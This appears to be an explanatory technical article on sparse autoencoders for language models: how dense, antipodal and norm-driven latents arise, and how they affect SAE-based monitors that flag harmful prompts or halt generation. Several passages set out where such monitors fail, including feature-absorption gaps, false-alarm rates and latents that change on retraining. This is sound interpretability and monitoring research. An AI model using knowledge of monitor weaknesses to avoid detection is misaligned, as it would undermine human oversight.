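# Dense and hub latents in sparse autoencoders and their effect on concept-based monitoring

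## How a sparse autoencoder's latents become a concept monitor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active units, called latents. Researchers train SAEs on language models hoping that each latent will represent one recognisable concept, such as French text, a city, or a request for help with a crime. A developer could then monitor a running model for a dangerous concept by checking the activations of a few latents. Many latents do seem to represent a single concept. Others activate on a large share of all text, miss part of the concept they appear to represent, or are the best match for many unrelated concepts. How much such a latent hinders monitoring depends largely on whether its behaviour comes from the model, the SAE's training, or the procedure used to label it.

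### Activation vectors and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. Most SAE research takes this vector from the residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers). Each layer computes an output from the current sum and adds it to the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that one could rotate all the axes of this sum and preserve the relevant computation, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to correspond to anything.

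The neurons in a layer's feed-forward block look more promising, since a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models for neurons that track any of more than 100 properties of text. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text is Python code. Many in the early layers were polysemantic, meaning that each fired on a large number of unrelated phrases.

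The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each contribute to several features, is superposition. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, while a concept is one that people have named and can label in data. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions but far more than d nearly perpendicular ones, and a model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. Any one neuron then contributes to several features. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

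Directions in activation space may be a better unit of analysis than neurons. SAEs depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a feature corresponds to a fixed direction in that space and that the dot product of this direction with the activation vector roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. In the strong version, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Researchers have found counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, so the hypothesis is best taken as an approximation that holds in some settings.

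### How an SAE encodes a vector

Suppose activation vectors really are sums of a few directions from a long list. It should then be possible to recover the list from the vectors alone, without telling the training procedure what to look for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a transformer with a single layer, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The network has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

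$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector x with one encoder direction per latent, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is z, the list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction and adds everything up, which gives the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

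$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) is a penalty on using too many latents, with λ setting its weight. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and its width is the number of latents.

In a small example, the activation vector is x = (3, 2) and an SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The encoder directions are the same, and all biases are zero. The dot products of x with these directions are 3, 2 and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The first two latents already account for the whole vector. The 0.2 arises because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. SAE variants differ mainly in how they remove values like this 0.2.

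Early SAEs used ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, together with an L1 penalty, which makes S(z) the sum of the activations. With ReLU alone, the 0.2 gets through, so all three latents fire and the decoder rebuilds (3.12, 1.84). Adding the penalty pushes the biases down during training, and with biases of −0.5 the third latent drops to zero. But the other two also drop, to 2.5 and 1.5, so the rebuilt vector is (2.5, 1.5). Lowering the first latent's activation by s adds s² to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by λs, so the loss is smallest at s = λ/2, which is 0.5 when λ = 1. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of an activation, not only on whether the latent is active, active latents come out too small, an effect called shrinkage. Training also has to hold the decoder directions at a fixed length. Otherwise it could shrink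 the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would reduce the penalty without turning any latent off.

Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The example SAE reconstructs (3, 2) exactly with k = 2, but produces (3, 0) with k = 1. The researcher now sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ, but that number is the same for every token, however much the token's vector contains.

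BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. If we add a second, much smaller vector, (0.4, 0.1), to the example and set k = 1, the two largest of the six activations are 3 and 2. Both belong to the first token, so it gets two latents and the second token gets none. The total squared error is 0.17, compared with 4.01 if each token had to have exactly one latent. In a trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. At run time, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so the method then uses a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches.

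*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, the activations in the example are 3, 2 and 0, and the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly. The penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, which removes the cause of shrinkage. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves this count the same, so ordinary gradient-based training gets no signal for the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the missing gradient from activations in a narrow window around the threshold. In effect, training raises a latent's threshold when the activations near it reduce the reconstruction error by less than λ, and lowers the threshold when they reduce the error by more.

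L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A latent's density is the share of tokens in a given corpus on which it is active. The densities of all the latents add up to L0, because both count the same activations. The SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, have 16,384 latents and an L0 near 100, so their average density is about 0.6%. Density varies widely between latents. Some latents are dead, meaning they never activate, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead in runs without countermeasures. Others are dense, meaning they are active on more than 10% of tokens. Density also depends on the corpus, so a latent for French would be rare in English web text but dense in the records of the French parliament.

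### Probes and scores

An SAE's loss does not refer to any concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between taking a network apart to find out what each part does and starting from a concept to find the parts that correspond to it. SAEs take the first approach and probes take the second, and a monitor that uses latents has to combine them.

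A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activation vectors. For an activation vector x, it computes w · x + b and predicts the concept when the result is positive. Logistic regression is the common way to find w. Setting w to the mean vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples takes less computation. In the experiments on true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), this difference-of-means direction classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

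A k-sparse probe is a classifier that uses at most k units. Gurnee and colleagues used neurons as the units, but they can also be latents. Trying every set of k units quickly becomes infeasible, so researchers tend to rank the units individually, for instance by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, and fit a classifier to the top k. With k = 1, this means finding the single latent that best tracks the concept. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 labelled datasets, fitting a one-latent classifier to every latent and keeping the best for each dataset.

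Suppose a latent fires on 60 of 100 harmful prompts and on 20 of 900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, is 0.60. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. Gurnee and colleagues use the balance between precision and recall as a clue to what a unit responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the concept, while high precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept is French.

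Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same latent has a precision below 3%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on how common the concept is and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many of a deployed detector's alarms will be false.

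### From latents to an alarm

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to stop a harmful answer while a model is still writing it. They start from a safeguard model trained to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe, and compute SAE latents from its activations at each token. They report better detection than safeguards trained on token-level labels. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that latents had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes across 113 datasets.

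Building the monitor begins with labelled examples. Fang and colleagues drew complete conversations from public safety benchmarks and gave each a single label, which takes far less work than labelling every token. The labels have to separate the concept from whatever tends to accompany it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. With other people's names as negative examples, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "anything political", and with random words it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". A harmful set full of chemistry questions and a benign set full of travel tips would have the same fault. Duplicates are also a problem if they appear in both the training and test data. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety probe based on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, with near-duplicates grouped before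 the split and every altered version of a prompt kept on the same side as the original.

Next comes the choice of latents. Fang and colleagues score latent j by its standardised mean difference,

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{unsafe} - \mu_j^{safe}}{\sigma_j^{unsafe} + \sigma_j^{safe}}$$

where μ is the latent's mean activation over the unsafe or safe conversations and σ its standard deviation. A latent with means of 2 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 scores 1.0. They keep the top 32. Kantamneni and colleagues rank by the absolute difference in means and then fit a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. The probe in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* fits all the usable latents at once under a penalty that favours zero weights.

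All of these procedures assume that the chosen latents are specific, meaning that they fire because of the concept and not because of something else that differs between the two sets. A high score cannot establish that. Fang and colleagues found that correlation and mutual information ranked latents much as their own formula did. This agreement supports the formula, but it does not rule out a problem with the data, since all three statistics come from the same examples. A written description of the latent cannot establish specificity either. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly on an automated test.

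Latents fire on individual tokens, but the labels apply to whole conversations, so each latent's activations have to be reduced to one value per conversation. Fang and colleagues take each latent's highest activation in the text, reasoning that a few words often carry the risk. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use only the last token and rely on the model to have carried the relevant information forward. Taking the maximum requires at least one of the chosen latents to fire somewhere in every text that contains the concept. Feature absorption, in which a narrower latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, can leave gaps that can't be found by examining only the texts the monitor catches. Taking the maximum also makes latents denser when density is measured by text instead of by token. A latent that fired independently on 1% of tokens would fire somewhere in 63% of texts 100 tokens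 long. At 10% of tokens, it would fire in practically all of them, so only the strength of its activation could carry any information.

The last step is to choose a threshold for halting generation. At each token of the answer, Fang and colleagues' monitor multiplies each chosen latent's activation by its score s, adds up the products, and stops the model if the sum exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also interrupts more harmless text. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation prompts. At that rate, a million benign prompts would produce up to 50,000 false alarms.

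Any such figure depends on the latents responding to new text as they did to the calibration set, including text that expresses the same thing in other words. Latents can also differ between SAEs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the latents recur, though the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to. A team that replaces its SAE therefore has to select its latents and set its threshold again.

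## Dense latents and whether training creates them

A team that retrains its SAE will probably find dense latents in the new dictionary too. These latents are active on so many tokens that seeing one active rules out very little, and a monitor would be simpler without them. Whether the team can safely remove them depends on where they come from. If the training objective creates them, a better objective would remove them with little loss. If they correspond to something the model represents on most tokens, removing them would lose that information or spread it over other latents.

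### How common dense latents are

The usual density cutoff of 0.1 is a convention, and comparisons between types of SAE depend on it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured densities over about ten million tokens in SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, an earlier design in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another determines how strongly. The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above the 0.1 cutoff than the Gated SAEs did. When the cutoff was 0.01, the Gated SAEs had about as many latents above it as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

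Dense latents were rare in all of these SAEs. Even at the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of the 131,072 latents (at most 78) fired on more than 10% of tokens. But dense latents make up a larger share of the latents active on an average token than of the dictionary. Each one adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 78 of them would account for at least 7.8 active latents per token on average, and L0 stayed below 100 in these SAEs.

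The share of dense latents can be higher in smaller dictionaries. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied JumpReLU SAEs for the smaller Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Their counts for the model's final layer imply about 105 dense latents among 16,384, or 0.6%. The share was steady through the middle of the model and rose in the last two layers, so the final layer is not typical.

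The comparison between Gated and JumpReLU SAEs suggests that the training objective matters. If the two parts of a Gated encoder share their weights, the SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and only the training loss differs. One plausible reason for the gap is that the original Gated loss includes an L1 term, which heavily penalizes latents that activate both often and strongly.

### Why an L0 penalty permits them

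The L0 penalty in JumpReLU training is λ times the number of active latents. If latent i has density $f_i$ and the dictionary has M latents, the average penalty per token is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i = \lambda M \bar{f}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the mean density. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, pointed out that this penalty depends only on the mean and not on how the densities vary around it. The same is true of TopK, where k fixes the sum of the densities but not their distribution.

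A dictionary of four latents with an L0 of 1 could have a density of 0.25 for every latent, or 0.97 for one latent and 0.01 for each of the other three. Both sets of densities add up to 1, so both incur a penalty of λ. The squared densities add up to 0.25 for the even set and 0.94 for the uneven one, so a penalty that includes them would be lower for the even set.

The L0 argument explains why training does not prevent dense latents, but not why they form. A latent that is active on half of all tokens incurs the penalty on each of them, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty on average. Something must therefore recur in the activation vectors that makes the latent's direction useful on many tokens. The L0 argument assumes this recurring structure without explaining where it comes from, so it can't settle whether the model or the objective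 is responsible for dense latents.

### Penalising frequency directly

Smith and colleagues added a squared term to the penalty. It can take the form

$$S = \sum_i f_i + \frac{1}{f_0}\sum_i f_i^2$$

where training estimates each density from the current batch, and $f_0$ sets the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary L0 term. With $f_0$ = 0.1, the even set of four latents costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and the uneven one costs 1 + 9.4 = 10.4, in units of λ. Making a latent slightly more frequent costs 1 + 2f/$f_0$ times as much as it would under L0 alone. For a latent with a density of 0.001 that factor is 1.02, so rare latents hardly notice the change, while at a density of 0.5 it is 11.

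The penalty includes a linear term because, as Smith and colleagues explain, squared terms alone would push all the densities towards the mean, removing the rare latents along with the dense ones. With the mean density held fixed, minimising the sum of squares is the same as minimising the variance of the densities. Many useful concepts are rare, so removing dense latents this way would not be worthwhile.

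Smith and colleagues ran the experiment as part of a project that also tested latents as detectors of harmful intent. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and compared SAEs using their quadratic-frequency penalty with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. They chose the penalty's parameter $f_0$ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Most of the dense latents disappeared from the resulting histograms, and the rest of the distribution kept its shape. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

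The year before, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents, so that removing dense latents from a JumpReLU SAE would also remove its advantage over Gated SAEs. In that last comparison, most of the advantage remained on this model and layer.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs had become easier to understand, using a standard automated method. A language model reads some texts that activate a latent and some that do not, and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent activates on other texts. The latent's score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations.

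Researchers usually average these scores over all latents, which gives a dense latent no more weight than one that fires once in a million tokens. Smith and colleagues instead recommend also reporting an average weighted by density,

$$A = \frac{\sum_i f_i a_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of latent i. This is the expected score of an active latent picked at random from the text. Suppose 990 latents have a density of 0.001 and a score of 0.8, while 10 have a density of 0.5 and a score of 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is only 0.22, because the ten dense latents account for five of the six latents active on a typical token.

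The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern across SAE types. With weighting, the quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. For most types, the weighted score fell as L0 rose. For the quadratic-frequency SAEs, it began to rise beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Within each SAE, more frequent latents tended to score lower, but even the quadratic-frequency SAEs had some latents that were both fairly frequent and interpretable.

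Smith and colleagues are unsure whether the new penalty is an improvement. They had not tried it on tasks such as steering a model or probing for concepts, and they suspect it may simply split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as opaque. Such a split would lower the penalty. Suppose a latent with a density of 0.5 becomes ten latents with the same decoder direction, each active on a different tenth of the original tokens. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but with $f_0$ = 0.1 the penalty drops from 3.0 to 0.75. A histogram would show one fewer dense latent, even though the SAE still writes the same direction on the same tokens.

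The weighted score is a partial check. Ten fragments with a density of 0.05 each have the same total weight as the original latent, so if they were just as hard to describe as the original, the weighted average would not change. It improved, which suggests that more than this simplest kind of split took place. But a fragment may be easier to describe just because it fires on a narrower range of text, whether or not the model treats that range as a unit. A commenter on the post similarly objected that dense latents could be basis directions for a subspace that the model uses all the time, and that splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. A member of the team replied that this was quite plausible.

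SAEs are still trained both with and without a penalty on high-frequency latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces Google DeepMind's later collection of SAEs, reports that a frequency penalty prevented these latents from forming in any of them. The SAEs for Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use JumpReLU with an ordinary L0 penalty. A monitoring team that uses an SAE from a public collection therefore inherits its developers' choice about dense latents.

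### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues kept the objective the same and changed the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and identified its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. Sun and colleagues subtracted the part of every activation vector that lies in this subspace. For instance, removing the direction (0, 1) from (3, 2) leaves (3, 0). They then trained a new SAE on what remained. If the objective produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the first.

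For comparison, the researchers selected an equal number of non-dense latents, removed the subspace those latents span, and trained another SAE. They ran the whole experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both widths, the SAE trained after removing the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the comparison SAE.

The comparison shows that the effect depends on which latents span the removed subspace, not only on how many. But it probably doesn't match the amount of variance removed, since latents that are active on many tokens tend to account for more of it. Dense latents may therefore form wherever the activations vary strongly on most tokens, and this subspace may not be special in any other way. A comparison matched for variance would help to decide that. In either case, the objective can produce dense latents only if something in the activations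 supports them, which the L0 argument assumed.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so dense latents are not a sign that training stopped too early. However, this result isn't evidence that dense latents come from the model rather than the training objective, because an objective that rewarded them throughout training would produce the same curve.

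### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent i an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\right]$$

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. The cosine is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two latents have opposite encoder directions and opposite decoder directions, the product is (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 as well as Gemma 2 2B.

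The pairs probably arise because latents in these SAEs cannot have negative activations. Suppose the model represents some quantity on every token as a position along a line, with a value of 3 on one token and −2 on the next. A latent that points in the positive direction can represent the 3, but the −2 requires another latent that points the opposite way. If the quantity is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on the rest, the two latents have densities of 0.6 and 0.4. An SAE that allowed negative activations would need only one latent, so the split into two comes from the design of the SAE, even if the line is real.

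Gao and colleagues had earlier proposed a less favourable explanation. They often found opposite latents among the ten densest in their SAEs for GPT-2 small, and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that the optimisation had failed and that the less dense latent cancelled spurious activations of the other. But a latent can cancel another only on tokens where both are active. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner that is never active on the same token, which is hard to reconcile with cancellation. Some pairs may still be of the kind Gao and colleagues describe, since they identified theirs from the decoder directions alone.

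### From a subspace to individual latents

Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents reflect dense features of the model. Their removal experiment is good evidence that the activations contain a subspace that leads SAEs to learn dense latents. The claim that each dense latent corresponds to a feature needs more support, because the experiment removes all the dense directions together. The result would be the same if the SAE had found the right subspace but divided it into arbitrary directions.

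*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents. A small example shows why sparsity fails to determine the individual directions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE has learned exactly these directions, and another has learned them rotated by 45 degrees, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If only the first feature is present, the activation vector might be (3, 0). The first SAE needs one active latent to rebuild it and the rotated SAE needs two, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the correct directions. If both features are always present, the vector might be (3, 1), and each SAE needs two active latents to rebuild it exactly. The penalty is then the same for both, so the directions an SAE learns depend on where its training started.

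Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that dense latents co-occur so often that an SAE may learn a basis that spans the model's dense features without aligning with any of them. Some individual latents still seem stable. Manual inspection of SAEs that Gao and colleagues had trained in various ways on GPT-2 small found the same few latents to be the densest, with densities of about 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2. A dense feature can still have a recognisable direction if it varies much more strongly than the others or if the data separate it from them in some other way. The rotation argument means only that one cannot assume this for a given latent.

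A dense latent might also combine many largely unrelated sparse features. Suppose that 20 independent features, each present on 2% of tokens, all point partly in the same direction. At least one would be present on about 33% of tokens, and a single latent along the shared direction could reduce the error on all those tokens. Removing that direction would eliminate the latent just as reliably as if it represented one dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined.

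They also observe, as the workshop abstract does, that some dense latents point in nearly the same direction as the SAE's decoder bias. A latent parallel to the bias increases or decreases a component that is present in every reconstruction. It may be tracking real variation in the activations, or it may be compensating for a bias that suits the average token but is too small for many others. In the second case, its activity would depend on how the SAE splits the reconstruction between the bias and the latents.

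Smith and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because activations can contain a subspace that is in use on most tokens while the penalty determines whether an SAE represents it with a few dense latents or many rarer ones. Sun and colleagues argue that their findings count against penalising dense latents, and would prefer SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. That would avoid breaking up a continuous signal, but it would not by itself produce individual latents with a clear meaning, because the choice of directions within the subspace would remain open.

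### Dense latents from a large k

The SAE's settings are a simpler cause of some dense latents. Gao and colleagues trained one SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512. Its mean density is 512/2,048, or 0.25, so its average latent is dense whatever the model represents.

A wider dictionary has a much lower mean density, but a large k can still produce many dense latents. Activation vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions. With 512 active latents per token, an SAE can rebuild most of each vector from the same few hundred directions, those along which the activations vary most. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without requiring sparsity. To look for such solutions, Gao and colleagues measured the average density of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. Many dense latents began to appear at around k = 256 and were especially common at k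 = 512. At k = 512, adding latents to the dictionary reduced the error much less, and removing a single latent affected more than a few of the model's output predictions. The latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

Alignment with the principal directions of variance in the residual stream does not explain all dense latents. The workshop abstract *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reports this alignment, but Sun and colleagues found it only in part. One antipodal pair consistently captured most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents had little in common with the top five components. Changing L0 or the dictionary width neither removed the aligned latents nor made them much more common.

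### High-norm tokens and the active budget

The way an encoder scores latents can also affect which ones are active. A latent's score is the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation vector, which equals the product of their lengths (norms) and the cosine of the angle between them. A token whose activation vector has a large norm therefore produces high scores for every latent that points even roughly in the same direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the dot product is the wrong score for most current language models, because these models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer's computations and so discard most of the information in its norm.

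The problem is most obvious with BatchTopK. In the earlier example, both available activations went to the token (3, 2) and none went to (0.4, 0.1). If the scores were cosines, each token would get one, because the two highest scores would be 0.97 for the small token and 0.83 for the large token, both with the latent (1, 0).

Naihin and Stambler use a score between these two extremes,

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

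where $w_i$ is the encoder direction and training sets a, b and $b_i$. With a = 1 the score is proportional to the dot product for encoder directions of equal length, and with a = 0 the norm has no effect. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with an average of 80 active latents per token. Training settled on a = 0.26 when all latents shared one value, and when each latent had its own, none went above 0.5. Overall reconstruction was as good as with the dot product. The best single latent for a labelled concept, however, reached an average accuracy of 0.81 across eight datasets when each latent had its own value of a, compared with 0.67 for the standard SAE.

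To find out why, they matched latents between the two dictionaries when both their directions and their activity were similar. Of the standard SAE's latents, 8,661 had a match and 55,789 did not. The unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, compared with an expected 25% if norm made no difference. On tokens where latents unique to the cosine-scored SAE were active, the standard SAE had 328 active latents and the cosine-scored one had 122. Most of the standard SAE's activity on these tokens seems to reflect their norm rather than their content.

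Few of these latents can be dense by the usual definition. If L0 is 80, at most 800 latents can have a density of 0.1 or more, so over 98% of the 55,789 must fall below that. Norm affects where an SAE's activity is concentrated, which is separate from whether a given latent fires on a large share of text. The two problems can look alike to a monitoring team because in both cases a latent fires on many texts that have no concept in common.

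Differences in the length of encoder directions may produce dense latents more directly. Under ordinary TopK, a token's norm scales all its scores equally and so does not affect their ranking, but the lengths of the encoder directions do. In short training runs of 50 million tokens, Naihin and Stambler found that 92% of latents were dead in a TopK SAE with dot-product scores. In their account, a few latents with long encoder directions were active on most tokens and left the others with no training signal. Giving all encoder directions the same length reduced the dead share to 81%. In AbsTopK, a variant that permits negative activations and keeps the k largest by absolute value, the same change reduced it from 92% to zero. They report the share of dead latents but not the density of the rest, so the link to dense latents depends on their explanation.

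The benefit of cosine scoring also varies. It was much smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 percentage points, and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use a different kind of normalisation. The standard SAE was better for sentiment, perhaps because the norm carries relevant information there. Naihin and Stambler could not train JumpReLU SAEs to a comparable L0 in their short runs, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to the JumpReLU dictionaries in which Sun and colleagues studied dense latents.

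Differences in token norm cannot fully explain dense latents. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it, and their SAEs still contained the recurring latents active on 20% to 40% of tokens.

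## What dense latents represent

The texts that activate a dense latent often have little in common, which makes the latent hard to interpret from examples alone. Sun and colleagues therefore also examined the latents' weights and changed some of their directions inside the model. They used one SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, taken from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Their automatic tests sort dense latents into six classes.

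| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Meaningful-word | AUROC when the type of word predicts whether the latent fires | Above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of topic changes under steering that go the intended way | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length in ten directions that barely affect token scores | Above 0.2 |
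| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted, or most suppressed, tokens that begin with the same character | At least 0.9 |
| Principal-component | Cosine with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

A few latents pass more than one test, and Sun and colleagues assign each one to the class whose test they trust most. Passing a test can still leave much of a latent's behaviour unexplained. For instance, a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

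### Position and word type

To test whether dense latents track position, Sun and colleagues computed the dot product of each activation vector with a latent's decoder direction on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They correlated this value with the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. Because they used the dot product instead of the latent's activation, the result shows that the direction carries information about position even on tokens where the latent is below its threshold.

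Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. Adding extra formatting newlines to a text did not affect a paragraph-tracking latent in layer 5, so it probably responds to real paragraph breaks rather than to newlines. It makes sense for position-tracking latents to be dense, since position is relevant to every prediction. For example, the length of a sentence so far helps predict a full stop.

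Position latents also occur outside Gemma and ordinary prose. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) reports similar latents in a model that reads molecules written as strings of characters. They are most prominent in the early layers and decline in later ones.

Many other dense latents in the early layers respond to the type of word. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word is labeled with its part of speech. Categories such as verbs predicted the latents' activity poorly. A broad group of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted the activity of many of them with an AUROC of about 0.8.

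An AUROC of 0.8 is a moderate score. If half of all tokens are meaningful words, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens would reach that score by firing on 69% of the meaningful words and 11% of the rest. The category of meaningful words is also only approximate. In one pair of opposite latents in layer 2, one fires on words heavy in meaning and the other fires on function words such as "the" and "in". But the second latent also fires on proper nouns, which count as meaningful words in the test.

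Parts of speech seem to correspond to groups of latents more than to single ones. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), probes for open classes, such as nouns and verbs, generally used more latents than probes for closed classes, such as articles. A set of 498 latents classified words about as well as the full SAE, and 12% of those latents were used for more than one part of speech.

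### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of tokens and seem to have a precise meaning within any one text. In one article, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, fired on passages about looking for a buyer. In another article, the same two latents seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

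Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe latent 7541 from five examples at a time. The descriptions included the band Greta Van Fleet and a particular series of books when all five examples came from the same text, but were as vague as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" when the examples came from different texts.

The researchers call these context-binding latents and suggest that the model uses such a direction as a register to record which of a text's topics is currently active. The topic would differ between texts, much as x stands for different numbers in different equations. Alternatively, the latent may represent the same abstract property in every text, one that nobody has named. For example, one side of the pair might mean "the main subject of this document" and the other "background to it".

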